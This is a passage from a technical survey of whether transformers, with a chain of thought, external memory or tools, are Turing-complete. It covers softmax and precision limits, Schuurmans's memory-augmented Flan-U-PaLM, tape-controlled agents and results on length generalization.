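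Zhou and Lu use a transformer that applies the same layers L times before it writes each token, which cuts both the context window and the number of tokens by a factor of L. The number of visible tokens would then be a poor measure of how much computation a model had done. However, they assume that the model's internal cache starts with suitable values, and they don't prove that reading a prompt in the normal way would put them there.

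### Softmax attention and rounded numbers

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, explain why the earlier proofs are not easy to convert from hardmax to softmax. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant makes softmax behave almost like hardmax, but in those proofs the gap between the best score and the next best shrinks as the text gets longer, so the constant has to keep growing.

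Jiang and colleagues used averages, which softmax computes well, to count how often each kind of token has appeared, instead of looking up any individual token. Counting is enough for universality because Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that a machine with a finite set of states and a few counters can simulate any Turing machine, even if it can only add fixed amounts to its counters and test whether they are zero. In the construction, each token in the chain of thought represents one move of the counter machine, so the model can recover the value of every counter by counting tokens.

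For example, to check whether a string has an even number of a's, the model repeatedly writes a token that means "subtract 2". The counter equals the number of a's minus twice the number of these tokens written so far. With four a's, the model writes the token twice, the counter reaches 0, and the model accepts. With three, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, and the system rejects.

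Counts don't record order, so this works only where order doesn't matter or where the letters come in sorted blocks. To handle arbitrary strings, Jiang and colleagues added a relative position code, the same one for every Turing machine, and had the model write filler tokens until the length of the text, in binary, encoded the input. For a string of 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet, this takes more than two million tokens before the computation begins. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that the number of tokens grows exponentially with the machine's running time, and that the precision needed grows in proportion to that time. The construction shows that softmax is not an obstacle in principle, but it is impractical.

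For problems that such counting programs can solve, Jiang and colleagues prove that an idealised learning procedure biased towards simple transformers will find a model that works at every length once its training examples are long enough. They also trained real networks on five arithmetic tasks, including recognising prime numbers, with inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of 201 to 300 symbols, accuracy was at least 99.7% for numbers written as rows of identical letters. For binary numbers, it was 100% with the position code and 0% without it. These networks learned from step-by-step traces of suitable counter machines, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would learn the procedure from answers alone.

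Brösamle and Eckstein's transformers use softmax attention and heavily rounded numbers, but their depth and width grow with the logarithm of the running time. The network stores each position in binary, spread over many numbers that are each −1, 0 or 1, instead of packing it into the digits of one number. This keeps the highest attention score far enough above the others that rounding does little harm. They calculate that rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, would be safe for context windows of up to about 10^38 tokens, whereas it can break the earlier constructions at short lengths.

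If the model writes a segment of text, ends it with a summary and continues from the summary alone, the model size required depends on how much memory the computation uses instead of how long it runs. This resembles the summarizing manager that Cui and colleagues proved to be no more powerful than a finite-state machine. A fixed window permits only summaries of fixed length, but Brösamle and Eckstein let the summary be as long as the simulated tape and give each memory bound a window and a model large enough to handle it.

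The proofs suggest different remedies for failure on long texts, so Brösamle and Eckstein could test them against each other. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that summarized solved very hard puzzles reliably, while models of the same size without summaries failed beyond a certain length. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, though it should have helped if precision were the bottleneck, as the older proofs suggest. Making the model larger did help. This evidence comes from one task, but it favours the assumptions of the newer proof.

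### Whether a growing family counts as Turing-complete

Cui and colleagues accept that these theorems are correct but deny that they establish Turing-completeness. Every proof they survey lets the window grow, and only two keep the precision constant. They count the window and the precision as part of the model, so they take each proof to describe a scaling family of models.

They compare this with a theorem about Boolean circuits that John Savage proved in 1972. If a Turing machine solves a problem in T(n) steps, then for each n, some circuit with a number of gates at most proportional to T(n)² solves it for inputs of length n. Nobody infers from this that circuits are Turing-complete. Savage's theorem is a bound on the circuit size that is sufficient. On this view, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem is similarly a bound on the window and precision that are sufficient.

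The comparison with circuits fits the strict definition, but it understates how closely the transformers in these families resemble each other. Circuits for different lengths may have nothing in common, whereas the constructions by Pérez and colleagues, by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Li and Wang use the same weights at every length. Only the window, the number of digits or the position code changes, and a short program could produce any member of the family. Akhlaghpour's comparison with added memory therefore suits them better. It suits Brösamle and Eckstein's transformers less well, because these need more layers and weights for longer computations.

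Unlike a growing queue, Li and Wang's version requires someone to choose the window before the run starts. No procedure can calculate how much memory an arbitrary Turing machine will need, for the same reason that a queue of constant length can't be universal. The user would therefore have to guess a window and restart with a larger one whenever the machine ran out of room. If the machine halts, some guess will be large enough. With that restart rule, it is reasonable to call the design Turing-complete. A deployed model with a fixed maximum window has no such rule, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

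### Negative results for a single transformer

If the software sets the context window, rather than the weights, a single transformer could perhaps be universal by reading an ever longer text. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for one fixed transformer that sees its entire history. The transformer uses softmax attention and rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between two tokens by angles. It succeeds if it eventually gives the right final answer on every input for which the Turing machine halts, whatever chain of thought it writes on the way.

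With fixed precision, the model fails at arithmetic, such as sums of the form 1+1+1+…, where each additional "+1" changes the answer. Once the model rounds its angles, the position code repeats after some distance C. Qiao and colleagues compare two very long sums, one with C more copies of "+1" than the other. The model can't distinguish the extra copies from a vast number of copies that both sums already contain. If rounding reduces their contribution to zero, the extra copies have no effect. If it doesn't, the contributions of the identical copies add up to more than the number format can hold, the total counts as infinite, and dividing by it makes every attention weight zero in both sums. Either way, each layer produces the same result for both, so the model writes the same text and gives the same answer to two different sums.

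This proof's treatment of overflow is a modelling choice, and the lengths it requires are far beyond practice. With three decimal places, C can be as large as 6,282, and the argument then needs about six billion copies of "+1" for each layer. The earlier counting argument applied only to a fixed window, but this theorem shows that even unlimited text doesn't make up for fixed precision in this architecture.

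Another pair of theorems concerns transformers with unlimited precision. Suppose someone changes one token, other than the last, in a text of length n. For a transformer with L layers, the vector of output scores then changes by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C now stands for a constant that depends only on the model. The reason is that a fixed model's attention scores stay within fixed limits, so no single token can get more than a constant divided by n of the weight. After one layer, the change at the end of the text is therefore at most of order 1/n. In the next layer, all the positions after the altered token carry small changes of their own. Adding up 1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n gives about ln n, so each further layer contributes another factor of ln n. Qiao and colleagues also construct transformers that reach this bound, apart from the constant, so no better general bound of this form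 is possible.

In arithmetic, changing one digit can change the answer, and flipping one bit always changes parity. To answer both versions of the input correctly, a model must at some point choose different tokens. If a fixed transformer must always prefer its chosen token to the runner-up by some fixed margin, the bound makes this impossible once the input is long enough. Greedy decoding needs no margin because it picks the top token however small its lead. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing-complete without further assumptions, though they prove that, under certain conditions, random training produces a suitable one with probability zero.

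They also suggest that the result matters in practice, because models that sample their tokens need some tokens to be clearly more probable than others. The theorem barely supports this for deep models. With 32 layers, (ln n)^31/n keeps rising until n is about 3 × 10^13, and it doesn't fall below 1 until n is about 10^68. Long inputs may well make real models less certain, but this bound doesn't explain why that would happen at the lengths people use.

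### Why the positive and negative theorems are compatible

Li and Wang's transformer is consistent with the theorem about fixed precision because its position code changes with the context window, so it isn't a single model in Qiao and colleagues' sense. The changing code lets it always mark the oldest token. A rotary code with fixed, rounded frequencies eventually repeats, so it can't mark the oldest token at every distance. If we freeze Li and Wang's code at one window length, their transformer becomes a finite-state machine and also fails on longer inputs.

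The sensitivity bound doesn't apply to their construction either. The bound holds only if every weight shrinks as 1/n, but hardmax gives the oldest token a weight of exactly 1, however long the window is. Under ordinary softmax, a token that scores 5 points higher than every other token in a million-token text has a weight of e^5 ≈ 148 against a total of about a million, or roughly 0.015%. Jiang and colleagues multiply the scores by ln n, so a lead of just 2 points makes the chosen token's weight n² times that of any other token. In the million-token text, that gives it more than 99.999% of the total weight. Because the multiplier grows with the length of the text, it violates the assumption that scores stay within fixed limits.

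Rounding can also help. Qiao and colleagues note that their sensitivity bound fails at finite precision, because rounding can remove small weights and later layers can amplify a small difference. Their proof that an agent with an external memory is Turing-complete uses rounding to copy tokens exactly.

In the table, n is the input length, t is the number of steps the simulated machine takes, and s is the memory it uses. Growth rates leave out constant factors.

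| Source | Window | Precision | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | n + t | Exact fractions | A transformer can simulate any Turing machine |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | n + t | log(n + t) | Polynomially many tokens solve exactly the polynomial-time problems |
| Qiu and colleagues | t log t | log(n + t) | One transformer computes any computable function, given the right prompt |
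| Li and Wang, one queue | s | Constant | Exactly as powerful as a Turing machine with memory s |
| Li and Wang, many queues | s | Constant | The same, with far fewer tokens per step |
| Jiang and colleagues | Exponential in t | t | Softmax attention is enough, but extremely slow |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | t, or s with summaries | log log t, or log log s | Softmax and rounding are enough if depth and width grow |
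| Qiao and colleagues | Unlimited | Constant | One fixed transformer fails at arithmetic |
| Qiao and colleagues | Unlimited | Unlimited | One fixed transformer fails at arithmetic if it must keep a fixed margin of confidence |

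## How an external memory or tool makes a fixed model universal

A model with a fixed window and fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine if ordinary software stores the tape. The queue of Schuurmans and colleagues does this, but the whole tape has to pass through the model's window at least once for every move of the head. In an earlier paper, *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) gave a model a separate memory, so each step of the Turing machine needs only one call to the model.

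### A language model as a processor

Schuurmans used Google's 540-billion-parameter Flan-U-PaLM without changing its weights. His design follows the stored-program computer that John von Neumann described in 1945, which keeps its program in memory along with its data. The language model acts as the processor, and a dictionary, a table that stores a value under each name, acts as the memory. A few lines of Python pass text between the two using simple pattern matching.

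The aim was to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states, named A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. The dictionary holds everything that the simulation has to remember:

- Each square of the tape has an entry under its number, and squares without an entry count as 0.
- The entry i holds the number of the square under the head.
- The entries A to O hold fifteen prompts, one for each state.
- The entry op holds a copy of the prompt to use next.

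In state A, the machine moves right whatever it reads. If it reads 0, it writes 0 and enters state B. If it reads 1, it writes 1 and stays in A. Prompt A expresses this rule as a short piece of code with a gap for the scanned symbol. The code sets the result to "B, 0, right", changes it to "A, 1, right" if the scanned symbol is 1, and ends with a request for the result.

Suppose the head is on square 42, which holds a 0, and op contains prompt A. One cycle then runs as follows.

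1. The software takes the prompt from op. To fill the gap, it looks up i and finds 42, then looks up 42 and finds 0.
2. The model receives the completed prompt, in which the condition is now "if 0==1". This is false, so the model should return the first result. In Schuurmans's notation, that is `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`.
3. The software replaces `%[B]` with the text of prompt B and `%[i]` with 42.
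4. It carries out the assignments, so that op contains prompt B and square 42 contains 0.
5. It adds 1 to i, which moves the head to square 43.

The next cycle uses prompt B and the symbol on square 43. The run ends when the machine reads a 1 in state J, because the correct reply then sets op to "halt".

### Why 29 checks cover every computation

The tape can grow to any length, but the model reads only one square at a time. It isn't given the head's position, which the prompts and replies call only i, so the prompt doesn't get longer even if the square's number has a million digits. The model therefore never runs out of room for addresses, unlike a chip such as the 6502.

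The completed prompt depends only on the machine's state and the scanned symbol. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations. In state F the machine does the same thing for both symbols, so prompt F needs no gap, which leaves 29 different prompts.

The rest of the proof is by induction. Before the first cycle, the software sets up the dictionary to match the Turing machine: the tape holds the same symbols, the head is on the same square, and op contains the prompt for the current state. If the two match at the start of a cycle and the model replies correctly, the software writes the right symbol, moves the head the right way and loads the right prompt, so they still match at the end. Therefore, if all 29 replies are correct, the simulation stays correct however long it runs. Because the simulated machine is universal, running a different program requires changing only the symbols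 on the tape, not the prompts.

Schuurmans sent the model all 29 prompts with greedy decoding, and every reply was correct. Because these prompts cover every possible case, the check proves the claim for that model, provided that the same prompt always produces the same reply. The later test of 2,027 rules relies on the same assumption. Cui and colleagues reasonably classify the result as experimental evidence, because it does not include a construction of a transformer that performs these operations.

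### The trouble with conditionals

Getting 29 correct replies required carefully designed prompts, which seemed to work only in a very terse form that is hard for people to read. Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour brittle and reports that some of the other models he tried didn't work.

Every prompt starts with the same worked examples, which include 13 of the 29 cases with their answers. The model can copy the answers for those 13, but for the other 16 it has to apply the pattern to a new combination of states and symbols.

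The conditionals caused the most trouble. Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to prompts of the form "if the symbol is 1, do this, else do that", so each prompt first sets a default result and then changes it if the symbol is 1. He also tried a universal machine with six states and four symbols, which needs three conditionals for each state. He could make that work only by adding states so that each prompt had a single conditional.

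A model with 540 billion parameters thus served as the processor of a universal computer even though it had trouble choosing between two strings. Schuurmans expected better models to have less difficulty. The later success with 2,027 rules is consistent with that expectation but doesn't test it directly, because those rules required the model to look up pairs of symbols instead of evaluating conditions.

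### Tools with finite memory

Schuurmans's dictionary can grow without limit. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares tools with unlimited memory to tools with finite memory. The paper treats the model as a finite-state controller that reads its input once and then, at each step, outputs a token, sends a command to the tool, or halts. The commands and the tool's replies come from fixed, finite lists.

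A finite-state model that uses a tool with finite memory is still a finite-state machine. For example, suppose a model with eight states uses a tool that stores a single bit, the parity of the input, and accepts the commands "query" and "flip". A model with 16 states can produce the same output on every input without the tool, if each of its states represents one of the original eight states and a value of the bit. Where the first model would send "flip", the second moves to a state with the opposite bit.

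In general, a model can replace a tool that has M possible memory states by adding about log₂ M bits to its own memory. For a tool with 1,024 states, that is about 10 bits. Zubić and colleagues summarise this by saying that finite tools add almost nothing. This is true of the class of problems the system can solve, but it could mislead in practice. A one-terabyte disk has about 2^(8 × 10^12) possible contents, so a model would need eight trillion extra bits to replace it. Such a disk could be extremely useful, although the system still couldn't compare strings of every length.

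The theorem also requires the tool to process its input as a finite-state machine would. Without this requirement, a tool with one bit of memory could set that bit to 1 if its input is a program that eventually halts, and to 0 otherwise. A model with this tool could solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. The theorem doesn't cover a calculator that accepts numbers of any length, even if it remembers nothing between calls, because its possible commands don't form a finite list.

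### An unlimited tape

The other tool that Zubić and colleagues study is a plain tape with the input already on it. It accepts four kinds of command: read the current square, write a given symbol there, move left, and move right. They show that this is enough for universality by constructing, for any Turing machine, a controller that stores the machine's state, the last symbol it read, and what it has to do next.

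With the rule from the earlier example, the controller starts in state A and sends "read". The tape returns 0. The controller sends "write 0" and "move right", then switches to state B and sends "read" again. Each step of the Turing machine takes at most three commands.

The controller's number of states is proportional to the Turing machine's number of states times its number of symbols, regardless of input length. If the Turing machine is universal, one controller can run any program written on the tape. In the equality task, a model without a tool needs at least 2^100 states to compare two 100-bit strings, but one small controller with the tape can compare strings of any length.

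Unlimited storage alone does not make a fixed model universal. A log that the model can write but never read can't influence what the model does. Zubić and colleagues leave the classification of stacks, counters and similar tools to future work, but standard automata theory covers some cases. A stack gives access only to the most recently added item. A finite-state machine with one stack can recognise a string followed by its mirror image, because the symbols come off the stack in reverse order, but it can't solve the equality task. A finite-state machine with two stacks is universal, because one stack can hold the tape to the left of the head and the other can hold the rest.

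A coding agent that can read and overwrite files has something close to a Turing machine's tape, as long as someone keeps adding storage. If it refers to lines by number, the numbers must fit in its context window. A million-token window has room for numbers with hundreds of thousands of digits, so this limit doesn't matter in practice. A command such as "go to the next line" would remove the limit.

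### From recurrent models to transformers

Zubić and colleagues prove their theorems for recurrent models, which carry a fixed number of bits from one token to the next. Their main example is the state-space model, a type of network that compresses all earlier text into a state of fixed size. They leave transformer controllers to future work, but much of the result also applies to them.

The theorem about finite tools applies to any transformer that sees only the latest N tokens, because such a system is a finite-state machine. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) likewise puts transformers in the same class as state-space models if every attention layer looks back over a fixed number of tokens. It excludes transformers that attend to the whole text because their memory grows with the text, so the theorem doesn't cover a system with a growing context.

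For the theorem about the tape, someone has to show that a transformer can act as the controller. A window of two tokens is enough, because the lookup-table transformer of Cui and colleagues can implement any rule that assigns an output token to each pair of input tokens. The model can use its own commands to remember the simulated state if each command token also names that state:

| Last two tokens | Next token |
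|---|---|
| "read, in state A" and the reply "0" | "write 0, then move right and enter B" |
| "write 0, then move right and enter B" and the reply "done" | "move right and enter B" |
| "move right and enter B" and the reply "done" | "read, in state B" |

Only the command in each token affects the tape. Since each new token depends only on the two before it, a transformer with fixed weights, fixed precision and a window of two tokens can control the tape. This shows that suitable weights exist. To show that a trained model can do the same, someone would still have to test every case, as Schuurmans did.

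The model must also be able to call the tool repeatedly. Malach and colleagues prove that models with fixed memory that can make only one call fail at tasks whose answers grow without limit, even with a chain of thought of any length. Suppose a tool returns a very long number and the model has to copy it. Once the model has read the tool's reply, everything it writes depends on its internal state. With a million bits of memory it has at most 2^1,000,000 states, fewer than the number of integers with 302,000 digits, so it can't reproduce them all. If it can make more calls, it can fetch and copy a few digits at a time.

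### An agent that edits its own memory

Qiao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a design more like today's agents. Their agent has a decision module and an execution module, both transformers with fixed weights and fixed precision. It also has a memory that holds a single string, and four simple tools.

In each cycle, the decision module reads the memory and determines whether to stop. If the run continues, a search tool copies a short segment of the memory and passes it to the execution module. The execution module returns a new version of the segment, and a replace tool writes it into the memory. The other two tools check for the stop signal and, at the end, remove auxiliary symbols from the output.

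The memory contains the tape of a Turing machine, with a code for the current state just before the scanned symbol. Suppose ⟨0001⟩ stands for state A and ⟨0010⟩ for state B, and the machine again reads a 0 in state A.

| Event | Text |
|---|---|
| The cycle starts with this memory | 1 1 ⟨0001⟩ 0 1 |
| The search tool copies the code and one symbol on each side | 1 ⟨0001⟩ 0 |
| The execution module returns the new segment | 1 0 ⟨0010⟩ |
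| The replace tool updates the memory | 1 1 0 ⟨0010⟩ 1 |

The replace tool also adds a blank at each end of the memory, so the head always has room to move.

For every Turing machine, Qiao and colleagues construct an agent of this kind that gives the same output on every input for which the machine halts. If the machine halts after n steps, the agent finishes within n + 1 cycles. The size and precision of the agent's transformers depend on the Turing machine but not on the input, and the tools are the same for every Turing machine. A single transformer can serve as both modules if an extra symbol in the input marks which role it has to perform.

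The same authors proved that a single fixed-precision transformer fails at arithmetic when it reads the whole text. The execution module avoids this problem by reading only a few tokens at a time, however long the tape is. The decision module reads the whole memory, so its window has to grow, but it only has to detect whether the halting state's code is present. The token that marks this state gets an attention score so far above the others that rounding reduces the other tokens' weights to exactly zero, at any length. The growing window also seems avoidable, because the short segment from the search tool already contains the state code.

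Like the other proofs, this one assumes that the transformers never make mistakes, but the real models that Qiao and colleagues tested as agents did.

### Whether the tool does all the work

A system that can run arbitrary Python programs is Turing-complete even if the transformer does almost nothing, because the model could respond to every input with the same tool call, which runs the input as a program. One objection to proofs about models with tools is therefore that they may only show what the tools can compute.

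The theorem of Malach and colleagues slightly qualifies this objection, because a single call to Python is not enough to cover all answer lengths if the model has to write out the answer itself. The objection still holds if the software delivers the answer directly, or if the answer is only yes or no.

To meet this objection, Schuurmans limited everything that happens between the model and the memory to operations a finite-state machine could perform. Finding a pattern such as `%[B]` needs only a fixed amount of memory. So does adding 1 to a number, because software that processes the digits from right to left only has to store whether to carry. Filling nested gaps to unlimited depth would need more than a finite-state machine, so his prompts never go deeper than two levels.

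This restriction keeps a Python interpreter out of the interface, but the interface could still leave the model with nothing to do. A Turing machine is a finite-state machine with a tape, so an interface limited to finite-state processing could contain the whole table of the 15-state machine.

Schuurmans's interface doesn't contain that table, but with different prompts it would work with a model that only repeats its input. Suppose prompt A is `op="%[A_]"`, where the software replaces the underscore with the scanned symbol. If the symbol is 0, the model receives and repeats `op="%[A0]"`. The software then looks up the entry A0 and loads it as the next prompt. This entry contains the reply from the earlier example, `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`. In the next cycle, the model repeats that too, and the software writes the 0, moves right and loads prompt B. Simulating one step of the Turing machine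 now takes two cycles, and the choice between the two cases has moved from the model to the dictionary.

The dictionary can do this because it compares names of any length to find the entry for a given square. No finite-state machine can solve this equality task. In the program that Schuurmans ran, the model contributed by evaluating the conditions, but his restriction on the interface doesn't force a model to do so.

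The tape of Zubić and colleagues is a better answer to the objection because it has no names to look up and can't choose between cases. A controller that always sent the same command would only read or rewrite one square forever, or keep moving in one direction, so the rules for what to do next must be in the model.

The agent of Qiao and colleagues passes the same test because the tools in the proof only search, replace, delete and check for a symbol, while the transition rules are in the weights of the execution module. The theorem as stated makes this less clear. It requires the tools to run in linear time, or time proportional to the length of their input, but a linear-time tool could carry out a whole step of a universal Turing machine, which would make the result trivial.

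*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) compares a model that relies on an external store to a person with pencil and paper. Someone who reliably multiplies large numbers on paper may fail without it, even when following the same rules, but we still credit them with knowing how to multiply. By the same reasoning, a model that controls a tape deserves credit for the rules it applies. In these proofs, however, the rules amount to a small table. The model in Schuurmans's system only ever receives 29 different prompts, so a lookup table with 29 entries would do as well as Flan-U-PaLM.

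### Why universality says little about ability

Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, argues that universality comes from memory and not from a sophisticated processor. He proves that a system can simulate a universal Turing machine if it can update its current state and look up its own history without error. His examples of universal systems include two very simple ones, Rule 110 and the mov instruction.

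Rule 110 is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. An eight-entry table determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Schuurmans originally planned to simulate Rule 110, but it can run arbitrary programs only if the row starts with an endlessly repeating pattern, so he switched to a machine that starts with a finite input. The mov instruction only copies data between a processor's registers and its memory. It can still make choices, because the data can determine which address it copies from, and the model that only repeats its prompt uses the same method. Paper folding is also universal, according to a 2023 paper by Hull and Zakharevich listed in the *‘computability’ directory*, a reading list by the writer Gwern Branwen.

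People nevertheless draw strong conclusions from universality. In *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) reply to critics who think language models are mimics that string together likely phrases without reasoning. They compare attention to a memory lookup and the rest of each layer to a processor. They conclude from the universality of this design that language models are not just parrots but computers "that have learned their own operating system".

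Being universal with an external memory doesn't show that a model reasons. Even a model that only parrots its prompt word for word can be the processor of a universal system. Lewandowski and colleagues also found that untrained networks with random weights could carry out every rule of a universal machine. Language models may well reason, but the evidence has to come from what they do on particular problems.

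Garrison also uses his theorem to explain recent progress. He cites the ARC Prize, a competition based on visual puzzles, where language models scored 5–14% with direct prompting and a system with test-time training reached 55.5%. He attributes the improvement to maintaining state better. But test-time training adjusts a model's weights on examples from the task at hand, rather than giving the model a memory to read and write. The result therefore supports the view that the processor matters at least as well as it supports his explanation.

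Universality is weak evidence of ability, mainly because a universal machine needs a program. To make Schuurmans's system sort a list of names, someone has to write a sorting program for the 15-state machine and put it on the tape along with the names. The model then answers the same 29 prompts as it would for a chess program or a weather forecast. It uses nothing it learned in training about names, sorting or chess. Cui and colleagues point out that a proof of Turing-completeness shows that a system can compute a function under some encoding, but not that the model can learn the solution, apply it to new cases or use it reliably.

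In practice, much of a Python tool's value depends on whether the model can write the right program for a new problem and notice when its program is wrong. Two models with the same interpreter are equally universal, even if only one of them can do this.

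## Whether training finds procedures that work at every length

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Training adjusts the weights to fit a finite set of examples, which can't include examples of every length.

Two rules for addition can agree on every short example and differ on longer ones. The school method adds column by column and carries. A truncating rule does the same but uses only the last ten digits of each number. The two rules agree on all 10^20 pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, but for 10,000,000,000 + 1 the school method returns 10,000,000,001 and the truncating rule returns 1. A model with either rule fits every example with up to ten digits, so no amount of such data determines which rule training will produce.

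"Length generalization" means performing correctly on inputs longer than any in training. More parameters don't guarantee it. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues, whose models had between 50 million and 3 billion parameters. After training on 15-digit addition, none could add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30 digits did generalize to 60, but beyond a certain point extra examples made little difference.

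### Which tasks should extend to longer inputs

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies an idealised learner. For each n, the learner takes the transformers with a context window of n tokens that are correct on every input up to length n/2, and picks one whose complexity is lowest or very nearly so. Complexity rises with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and the amount of attention given to distant tokens because of their position alone.

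Their main theorem gives a condition under which the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n, for every sufficiently large n. The condition is that a single procedure solves the task at all lengths and uses positions in only two ways. It may refer to tokens a fixed distance back, and it may use the remainder after dividing a position by a fixed number, for example to treat odd and even positions differently.

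The proof works by elimination. The correct procedure has some fixed complexity, and only finitely many procedures are that simple or simpler. Each wrong one among them makes a mistake at some length. Once the training examples are long enough to include a mistake by each of these, only correct procedures remain.

To find out which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues used C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. For instance, a program can check whether a string contains "ab" by marking every b with an a just before it, counting the marks, and accepting if there is at least one. For the majority task, which is to check whether a string has more a's than b's, a program compares the two counts. Any task with a C-RASP program meets the theorem's condition.

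No C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings. Huang and colleagues prove that if an input of 2N symbols is cut in half, everything such a program computes in the second half depends on at most C · log N bits of information about the first half, where C is a constant. Copying N random bits requires all N of them, which is more than C · log N once N is large enough. Addition has no C-RASP program either, because adding zero to a number amounts to copying it. Parity also has none.

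Copying becomes possible if no symbol occurs twice, because the model can find the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and output the symbol that came next. When a symbol repeats, the model can't determine which earlier occurrence to continue from.

### An experiment with 17 simple languages

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions by training small transformers from scratch on eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages. The training inputs had up to 50 symbols, and the test inputs up to 150. Some models had a learned code for each position, and others had none. An answer on a regular language counted as correct only if the model was right at every step of the string.

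The authors found C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 languages and proved that the other four have none. At lengths of 101 to 150, the transformers with position codes succeeded on the 13 and failed on the other four. The results for the algorithmic problems also matched the predictions. Standard measures of difficulty from circuit theory predicted the results much less well. One of them ranks copying and addition as easier than majority, but the transformers generalized to longer inputs on majority and had trouble doing so on the other two.

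One of the four failures is on the task of determining whether the last symbol other than 2 in a string of 0s, 1s and 2s is a 0. A finite-state machine needs only two states for this, but a transformer has to find the last 0 or 1, however many 2s follow it. Many universality proofs depend on a similar step, in which the model looks up the latest symbol written to a square of the tape.

The test was somewhat generous, because each model's size and learning rate were chosen partly by its accuracy on lengths of 51 to 100. Even the longest inputs were only three times the training length. But the test was generous on all the tasks, so that doesn't explain why the four languages failed.

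### How long the training examples have to be

The theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees success once the examples are long enough, but it does not specify that length. Yang and colleagues asked whether anyone could calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program to be learned. They assumed a perfect learner that sees every string up to that length with the right answer. This learner can be certain of its program only if every program of the same size or smaller that gives the same answers on those strings also gives the same answers on all longer ones.

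For C-RASP programs with as few as two layers of counting, provably no function that a computer could calculate gives an upper bound on the necessary length.

The proof encodes equations as strings. To represent x · y = z with x = 2 and y = 3, it uses the string

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

(without the spaces), which contains two x's, three y's and six z's. A C-RASP program can compare counts to check that every block contains as many z's as there are x's. The capital letters are a second set of symbols that let the program reset its comparison after each block. For any polynomial equation, Yang and colleagues combine such checks into a program that accepts a string only if it encodes a whole-number solution.

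If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string, so it is equivalent to a program that always answers no. If someone could calculate a length by which any two programs of a given size that aren't equivalent must have disagreed, they could settle whether the equation has a solution by running the program on every string up to that length. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no procedure can settle that question for all such equations, so nobody can calculate the length.

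This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' guarantee. A sufficient length exists for each task, but no general method can determine when a learner has reached that length.

The situation is better if the transformer also rounds the numbers inside its attention to a fixed precision. Yang and colleagues prove that examples of exponential length are then sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. For example, a transformer with 16 bits of precision can accept exactly those strings that contain at least 2^16 = 65,536 a's, so on any string shorter than that it behaves like a model that rejects everything. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also proves that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on all strings up to a certain length agree at every length.

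Yang and colleagues suggest that their results are one reason why real transformers always seem to degrade once inputs reach some length. That is possible, but the theorems concern the hardest programs of a given size. Majority is much easier, and an earlier result they cite implies that quite short strings are enough to identify it. A learner may also find the right program long before its data rule out all the others, particularly if it favours simple programs.

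### Training on the steps of a computation

Developers can train a model on traces, which are written records of each step, instead of on questions and answers alone. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on traces of counter machines, and it worked at three times the training length, but for binary numbers they needed a special position code. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) say in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that nobody has yet used that code to train language models.

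Kraus and colleagues found that, with standard position codes and a fixed vocabulary, if a C-RASP program can produce both the trace and the answer, the problem belongs to TC⁰. This is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Transformers without a chain of thought are already limited to TC⁰. With one, transformers with suitable weights can solve problems far beyond TC⁰, but the guarantee of length generalization doesn't extend that far. It doesn't cover tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements, a problem that most theorists place outside TC⁰.

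The barrier disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the input. Kraus and colleagues give each square of a Turing machine's tape its own "signpost" token, so the model can refer to a square by name and doesn't have to find it by position. The trace also records changes instead of values. Suppose the entries for square 7 are

0→1, 1→0, 0→1.

The square has changed to 1 twice and from 1 once, so it must now hold a 1. The model can work this out by counting, without knowing which entry came last. This avoids the lookup that the transformers failed at in the experiment with regular languages.

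With both devices, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, with a trace a constant factor longer than the machine's running time plus the length of its input. The vocabulary has to grow, so the result applies to a family of systems of increasing size rather than to one fixed system. N/2 signposts are enough for a model with a window of N tokens.

The trace format also matters in ordinary training. Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. For parity, they used a trace that alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has one more word than the input has 1s. The string 1101 has three 1s, so the trace is "even, odd, even, odd", and its last word is the answer. The model only has to compare the number of words in the trace with the number of 1s in the input. Models trained on this format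 remained accurate at twice the training length, while models trained on a more conventional trace failed. On the task with five objects, models with signposts performed well up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved performance further.

These figures come from the best three of seven training runs, chosen partly for their accuracy on longer inputs, so they indicate what training can achieve with a good format rather than what it usually achieves. Working at double the length is also far from working at every length.

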